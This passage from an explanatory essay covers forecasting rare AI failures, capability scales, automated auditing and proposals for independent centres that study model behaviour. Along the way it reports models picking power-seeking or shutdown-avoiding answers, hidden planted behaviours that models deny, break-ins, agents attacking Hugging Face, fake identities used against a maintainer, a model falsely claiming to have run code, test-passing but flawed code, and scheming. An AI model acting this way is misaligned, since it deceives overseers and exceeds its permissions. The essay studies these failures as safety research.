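5. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected in use.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the probability of a bad reply that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. The team assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ

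where C and k come from the ten highest probabilities. For example, suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a bad reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, and the formula halves it again with every further factor of ten. One query in 10,000 would then have at least a 1% chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 10% chance. A tester who asked each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no bad reply.

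Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples of these and checked them against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error across all sizes was about 50-fold, so some forecasts were very far off.

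Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the queries instead of concentrating on the most extreme ones.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated harmful instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of producing the keyword.

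The team also tested the method on misconduct that no user requested. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. On average, the forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points on questions where no system prompt in the sample made the bad choice the more likely one. The 14-point error is more relevant to developers, who most need a forecast when their tests have found no failures. A model's answer to such a question may also differ from what it would do as an agent.

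The experiments forecast failures over at most 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion in use would have to forecast over a million times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking would require generating millions or billions of queries. They also did not study how the forecasts hold up when the queries in use differ from those in the test. People who want dangerous information will change their requests once they learn what a model refuses, so a forecast based on past requests may soon be out of date.

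### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

Forecasts of rare failures need a large supply of similar queries, but people often want to know whether a model can do a task it has never been given. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, an approach meant to predict this from what the task requires. José Hernández-Orallo worked on both ADeLe and the method for measuring propensities.

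A language model first rates the demands of each test question on 18 scales, usually from 0 to 5. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. The researchers then give the rated questions to the model they want to assess. The assessed model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

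A language model with an ability of 4 in logic and 2 in social science would probably fail a question that demands level 4 in social science, however easy the logic. The ratings therefore suggest a reason for the failure, which an average score does not. The researchers made their forecasts with a separate statistical model, trained on the ratings, a measure of how easy each answer is to guess, and one language model's past successes and failures. It predicted that language model's chance of success on new questions.

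They tested 15 models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and measured how well the forecasts separated successes from failures, again using AUROC. The average AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of training and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. Using a model's average score as the forecast would give 0.5, because every question would get the same chance of success. The predicted chances were close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks.

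A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of each question did equally well on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The ratings transfer better, but their AUROC for reasoning models still dropped by 0.05 to 0.11 on new benchmarks. Users most need forecasts for these models, which now dominate the field. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to their training data, which lacked some combinations of demands and had too few very hard questions. If they are right, a broader set of questions would help.

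Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports that the method predicts success or failure on new tasks with roughly 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The 2025 paper gives an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones, so the article may be describing the first figure as accuracy. Unlike AUROC, accuracy can be high even when the predictions identify no failures. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been 84% accurate.

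The ratings also help explain conflicting test results. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that studies of whether models can reason reached opposite conclusions because their tests demanded very different levels of the same abilities. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a harder one.

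ADeLe would probably not have predicted the car wash failure. The question requires little knowledge and only a short chain of reasoning, so most of its ratings would be low and ADeLe would predict success. The scale for unusual questions might have slightly lowered the predicted chance of success, but the method works best when models fail because a task is hard.

This work also does not forecast what a model will tend to do. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe it as purely about capabilities and suggest adding safety demands later. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have begun similar work on propensities, rating the range of a tendency that each task tolerates.

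*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the approach from four tendencies to 28, including agreeableness, need for power and willingness to answer without the necessary knowledge. The researchers had one language model write 8,376 questions, each for a particular range of a tendency, and another rate them without seeing that range. The second model's ratings matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The ratings are therefore fairly consistent, but the team did not use them to estimate any model's tendencies. In the earlier work, adding tendencies improved predictions mainly on tests where half the questions had no answer in the text provided, so models that tended to answer anyway made errors.

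### Models that audit other models

In automated auditing, one language model (the auditor) searches for bad behaviour in another (the target). The auditor writes a scenario, plays the user, and sometimes simulates the results of the target's tool calls. It adjusts its approach after each reply, and a judge then scores the conversation. An auditor can try thousands of situations in the time a person would need for a few, and unlike a fixed test, it can follow up on a slightly odd answer.

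To measure how well auditors work, researchers need models whose faults they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users or secretly favouring a particular country, and does not admit to it when asked. The team gave an investigator agent different sets of tools, and the most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the target model.

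The success of the audits varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from artificial documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour itself. Stronger training against confessing also made the audits harder.

This variation makes it difficult to know how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose that a developer initially sees a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds such faults 70% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to

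(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

If the audit finds them only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 17%. These percentages are invented, and a developer would not know which detection rate applied to an accidental fault. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

An audit that does find a failure reveals little about how often users will meet it, because the auditor deliberately looks for situations in which the target fails. Let u be the share of real conversations that resemble the auditor's scenario, and f the target's failure rate in that scenario. The failures that users meet in N such and other conversations include

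N · u · f

An audit can estimate f, how often a model fails in a given scenario, but not u, how often that scenario occurs in real use. If a model fails half the time in a scenario that occurs once in a million conversations, a billion conversations will contain about 500 such failures. If the scenario occurs once in 10,000 conversations, there will be about 50,000. The auditor's transcripts would be identical in both cases. Estimating u requires records of real use, which is one reason OpenAI's tests built from real conversations are useful alongside audits.

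Jones and colleagues likewise object that any search that optimises for bad behaviour can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. Nor does the 3/n limit apply to an audit that finds no failures, because the auditor's scenarios are not a random sample of use. Audits are still valuable before release, because a developer can try to fix a serious failure without knowing exactly how common it would have been.

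### Which failures each method can reach

These methods need different information, and some could plausibly have warned of particular cases. The matches in the table between methods and cases are judgements, because nobody applied the methods to them in advance.

| Method | What testers need | What it might have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from smaller models | Results on the same task at several sizes | None of the seven cases directly |
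| Testing a sample of real requests | A way to score the behaviour | Flattery in GPT-4o |
| Extrapolating from near misses | The above, plus each request's chance of a bad reply | Rare but dangerous flattery, such as praise for starving oneself |
| Rating the demands of tasks | Rated tasks and the model's results on them | Coding and office tasks that were too hard for the model |
| Automated auditing | A description of bad behaviour and a realistic setting | Emergent misalignment and the Claude break-ins |

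Auditing would probably have found emergent misalignment quickly once the insecure code model existed. The model gave misaligned answers to the eight selected questions 20% of the time, so a sample of ten answers would include at least one misaligned answer about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The version that misbehaved only after a trigger would have been much harder for an auditor to catch. None of the methods would have predicted before training that insecure code would have this effect.

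Predicting the break-ins would have required the right setting as well as a capable auditor. Anthropic reproduced the behaviour in a simulation, but only after its researchers had learned from the incidents what to simulate.

Testing a sample of ordinary conversations would have caught the frequent mentions of goblins only if someone had already thought to count them. An auditor looking for deception or dangerous advice would probably have overlooked a playful metaphor.

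The methods could forecast whether a chatbot would name the right illness, but not whether a frightened person would mention the important symptom or act on the answer. Simulated patients did better than real people in the Oxford trial, so forecasting how people will use a chatbot's advice still requires a trial with people.

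## The case for research centres that study model behaviour

Few organisations have the staff, money and access both to run trials with the public and to study records of real conversations. Some researchers have therefore argued for centres devoted to studying how powerful general-purpose models behave. Different authors supply different parts of the argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

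1. Nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its design or its benchmark scores, so researchers have to study it.
2. Studying it takes access to the strongest models, computing power and teams that last for years.
3. Developers lack the independence or the motive to do enough of this work and publish it.
4. Universities lack the means.
5. Society therefore needs dedicated centres.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion could still be wrong, because grants to small groups or legal duties on developers might achieve the same aim more cheaply.

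### Studying models as biologists study animals

The first premise owes much to *Machine Behaviour*, an article that Iyad Rahwan and 22 colleagues published in *Nature* in 2019. They came from fields including computer science, economics and biology, and they proposed studying AI systems partly as biologists study animals, by observing them and experimenting on them in realistic surroundings. They adapted four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen had asked about animal behaviour. Applied to the goblins in GPT-5, the questions would be:

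- Mechanism: what inside the model makes it write "goblin"?
- Development: how did it acquire the habit during training?
- Function: what effect of the habit kept it in place?
- Evolution: how did the habit reach later models?

OpenAI explains the last three fairly well (it rewarded a playful style, that reward favoured creature words, and it recycled training data) but says little about the first.

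Rahwan and colleagues also distinguished between the behaviour of single machines, groups of machines, and machines and people together. Most benchmarks test one model by itself. The Oxford medical trial studied people and machines together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board, and a test of one agent could not have shown how they behaved as a group.

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic warned that studying harms in small models may give a misleading picture of large ones. The seven cases support the first premise well, since good scores had given no sign of any of the failures. But a benchmark is also a way of observing behaviour, so the premise is a reason to supplement scores with other kinds of study rather than abandon them.

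### What the work requires

The second premise is true of only some questions. Anyone with an internet connection could ask a chatbot about the car wash. Li and colleagues needed open-weight models to measure how distance affected the answers, and the Oxford researchers needed participants more than computing power. But tracing the goblins to their source required OpenAI's reward signals and training data, and finding the break-ins that the victims had missed required Anthropic's records.

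The need for lasting teams is easiest to see where a team had too little time. OpenAI at first invited METR's investigators of the Hugging Face attack for only two days. Even with the extra days it later allowed, they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

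### Whether developers do enough themselves

Developers study their own models more closely than anyone else does, and they publish some embarrassing results, so the third premise is mainly about incentives. In Mint's 2024 article *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, says that without hard constraints, a company in a race can easily convince itself to cut its safety work short.

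An outside review can show whether a company's reasoning holds up. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on catastrophic risk from Claude models automating research, and judged that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to cover changes that Anthropic planned to make. The episode only partly supports the premise, because Anthropic had opened its argument to outside criticism.

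Companies also have reasons to withhold what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The details of how a company trained a model may be both valuable to competitors and necessary for judging the model's risks.

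A better reason for outside research, whatever developers' motives, is that no single team can explore every productive idea for testing a model's conduct. Anthropic made this point about the 2025 exercise in which it and OpenAI tested each other's models, VentureBeat reports. The exercise covered only models already released to the public, as OpenAI's researchers explained, so it could not have stopped a flawed model from reaching users.

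### What universities can and cannot do

Pierre Baldi of the University of California, Irvine, points out that no university has the computers to train a leading model. GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train, and Baldi estimates that the cost has risen about tenfold with each generation. Ganguli and colleagues had already documented a widening gap between academia and industry in developing large models. They recommended narrowing it with shared computing infrastructure, so that researchers outside the companies could analyse such models.

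However, researchers can study a leading model without training one, as university researchers did in the Oxford trial and Stanford's experiments on flattery. Academics in Italy used poetry to get bomb-related instructions from a model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Universities may even be better prepared than companies to run trials with the public, because they have long experience of recruiting participants and reviewing the ethics of such work.

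Universities mostly lack information about training. Stanford CRFM compiles what companies disclose, but its *Anthropic Transparency Report* can list only general sources for Anthropic's training data, such as web crawling, licensing and human annotation. Nobody could trace a model's verbal habit to its origin from a list like that. The fourth premise is therefore right about causes that lie in training and wrong about much of the rest, and more computing power alone would not supply the missing information.

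### A CERN for AI and an AI "telescope"

The most ambitious proposals would give researchers public models to study. *Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a European institution named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It would work on the reliability and inner workings of models, build promising approaches into large systems, develop applications for social problems and improve hardware. CFG estimates that the institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, with funding from the EU, member countries and private partners.

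Ultimate control would rest with the member countries, initially EU and EEA states and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Two independent expert boards would advise, one on whether the work still served the institution's mission and the other on scaling and deployment. Programme directors would fund outside teams, while in-house staff would handle work that needed tight security.

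Baldi wants an AI "telescope", which would be the largest data and computing centre on Earth, where scientists could build the most powerful AI systems and study their safety. Hundreds of permanent staff would work with thousands of academic laboratories. Baldi expects it to cost more than $100 billion over time and perhaps $1 trillion over two decades, compared with about $10 billion for the James Webb Space Telescope. He would prefer several democracies to share the cost and governance, but accepts that security concerns might lead to a purely American project.

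Most of this money would pay for building AI. CFG wants its institution to eventually be able to improve the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems, which goes well beyond finding out why models fail. Its plan would cost more than 100 times as much each year as the UK's AI Security Institute, which spends about £66 million.

A public laboratory that trained its own models could do experiments that no one outside the AI companies can do now. It could train the same model with and without a reward suspected of causing a failure, or train many copies to see how much their behaviour varied. The results might not carry over to commercial models, since some behaviours depend on how a particular company trains its models. Such a laboratory would therefore be more useful for learning how failures arise in general than for checking whether a new version of ChatGPT has a particular failure.

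### Centres at work in late 2026

Much smaller centres already exist. The table uses staff and budget figures from The New York Times, Mint's *AI oversight*, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* and METR's own pages.

| Centre | Staff | Money | Access | One finding about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 100 | About £66 million a year | Tests models before release, but gets no information about training | Mythos 5 used fake identities against a real software maintainer |
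| US centre (CAISSI) | No permanent director | $10 million a year | Depends on cooperation from developers | Models mostly answer chemistry questions they have flagged as potentially dangerous |
| METR | 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leaders | About $71 million in pledges over six months | Employee-like at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | An agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review |
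| Apollo Research | Six in its team at OpenAI | – | Selected unreleased models and training data at OpenAI | Several models could scheme when strongly pushed towards a goal |
| Transluce | – | – | Selected unreleased models and test results at OpenAI | A pre-release version of o3 claimed to have run code that it could not run |
| University groups | Varies | Mostly grants | Public apps, developer interfaces and open-weight models | People did no better at choosing medical care with a chatbot than without one |

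The British institute has more money and staff than any other government centre. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, The New York Times reports, and it tells the companies about them so they can fix them. It has no regulatory power and keeps much of its research private. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many have turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

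The American centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is in a much weaker position. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. AP reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* adds that three senior officials were due to move. Even if the centre is independent of the companies, it still depends on the government of the day. Critics fear that politics will affect its findings, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring it more influence and money.

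A benchmark can reveal unexpected behaviour when its makers compare a model's judgements with its actions. The centre and its partner, the company Scale AI, tested about 30 models on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The researchers expected models to refuse more often on questions the models themselves judged high in risk and low in benefit, but found no such relationship, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

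METR mainly studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents. It found the gap between passing tests and passing human review by rerunning an agent on a small set of real software tasks (METR, 2025). In December 2024, Apollo Research reported its result on scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* notes that the study covered six models and pushed them strongly towards a goal, so it showed what they could do but not how often they would do it.

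### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff roughly the same access as its own risk assessors have. They have company computers, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* attributes the last restriction to fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for Anthropic's competitors.

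According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators get less access. In the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, the biosecurity group SecureBio does narrow reviews and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions.

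Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic chose METR, while banks do not choose their examiners.

Small audit teams are also a problem. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. A rough calculation supports this. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins picked out 9.2 million records. Six people each reading one record a minute, eight hours a day and 230 days a year, would need about 14 years to read them all.

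METR's team could read a random sample of 3,000 records in little more than a day. If none contained misconduct, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%. But Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, and a random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have had only about a 12% chance of including a break-in. The team will therefore have to let AI tools do much of the searching, and the quality of its work will depend partly on how well it can check those tools.

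### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | Main limit |
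|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | OpenAI approves in advance which staff it can talk to |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model conduct | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
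| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | – | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. OpenAI can also request a delay in publication under the terms it announced for the programme.

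Apollo can publish what employees tell the assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but if a decision was not recorded in writing, it may be impossible to establish an employee's account of it without OpenAI's confirmation.

Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

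Mowshowitz thinks the four projects are worthwhile but fall well short of what Altman promised, and points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That seems right. Apollo's project could detect a model that hides misconduct, but it might not reveal that managers had ignored a tester's warning, which happened in a mild form with GPT-4o. Anthropic's agreement lets METR report on the company's practices as well as its models.

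### Objections to the argument

Developers found or explained several of the failures themselves. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward, and Anthropic found its own break-ins. Both companies had records that nobody else could see, so their success does not show that outsiders with the same records would have done worse. Developers will probably remain quicker at tracing causes, but an outside centre can check their explanations and study problems that a company has little commercial reason to pursue. A company has less incentive to look for a problem that would delay a release and cost it money than to fix one like the goblins, whose removal improved a product.

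The work on the car wash question also weakens the argument, because it needed only public access and open-weight models. Good open-weight models are also getting closer to the best closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A small team can therefore do useful research on many questions without any agreement, but researchers cannot use an open-weight model to find out what a particular company's reward signals taught a different model.

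Centres may also come to depend on the companies they study. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from developers. Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). A centre with enough money can buy computing instead of relying on credits, but only a model's developer can give it access before release. A company that dislikes a centre's findings can therefore decline to renew its access agreement, and only a legal right of access would remove that pressure.

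Research centres may struggle to study models as quickly as companies release them. METR, in a statement quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in*, described independent groups as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to build benchmarks fast enough. The British institute showed that some work can keep up by publishing its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Deeper studies will often describe models that people no longer use, but they can still be valuable if the cause of a failure outlasts the model, as with the patients who left out an important symptom.

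Finally, studying models can help developers make them more powerful. A test that exposes a weakness gives developers something to train on, and research on getting the best performance out of a model helps anyone who sells one. This risk is greatest for proposals like CFG's, which aim partly to advance capabilities. A centre that only observes models poses less risk, particularly if it keeps its test questions private. Such a centre also holds secrets that others may want to steal. METR reports in *Updates* that attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

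### Other ways to gain the same knowledge

Governments could require developers to report incidents, which would cost little and produce evidence about real use that tests cannot supply. In 2025 METR advised the US government to prepare for rules on reporting large training runs and on outside oversight. Britain's 2026 budget includes £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

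A duty to report works only for incidents that somebody recognises. Anthropic could not have reported the January break-in before August, because it did not know about it. Nobody would have filed a report on goblins, and a single flattering reply does not look like an incident. Reporting would help most with serious, visible failures and much less with common habits that do a little harm each time.

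Paid audits would give outsiders more access to a company. The developer hires a firm to check its models or procedures against an agreed list, and the firm gains experience by auditing several companies. But an auditor that reports too many problems may lose the next contract, and a fixed list suits known failures better than unexpected ones. Funding audits through a levy on developers, and having a public body choose the auditors, would reduce the first problem. The second would remain unless auditors had time to follow up on oddities not on the list.

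Grants to many small groups have the best record of finding surprises cheaply. A small non-profit helped discover emergent misalignment while studying something else. Variety helps because nobody knows in advance which odd question will matter. Suppose a single large centre has a 60% chance of noticing a certain failure, while each of ten small groups, working independently, has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one of the small groups notices it is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In practice the advantage would be smaller, since groups that use similar methods tend to miss the same things.

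If the failure is visible only in training records that the groups cannot see, none of them can find it, however many there are. Britain's institute spends £66 million a year, which could fund 330 grants of £200,000, but none of the recipients could have traced the goblins to a reward signal without OpenAI's data.

The case for a dedicated centre is therefore strongest for work that needs confidential records and people who know how to read them. This work needs a centre closer in size to METR or the British institute than to a particle accelerator. The centre could also run experiments for small groups, much as Baldi's telescope would serve thousands of laboratories. Anthropic's current agreement allows little of this, since even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see what the six-person team sees.
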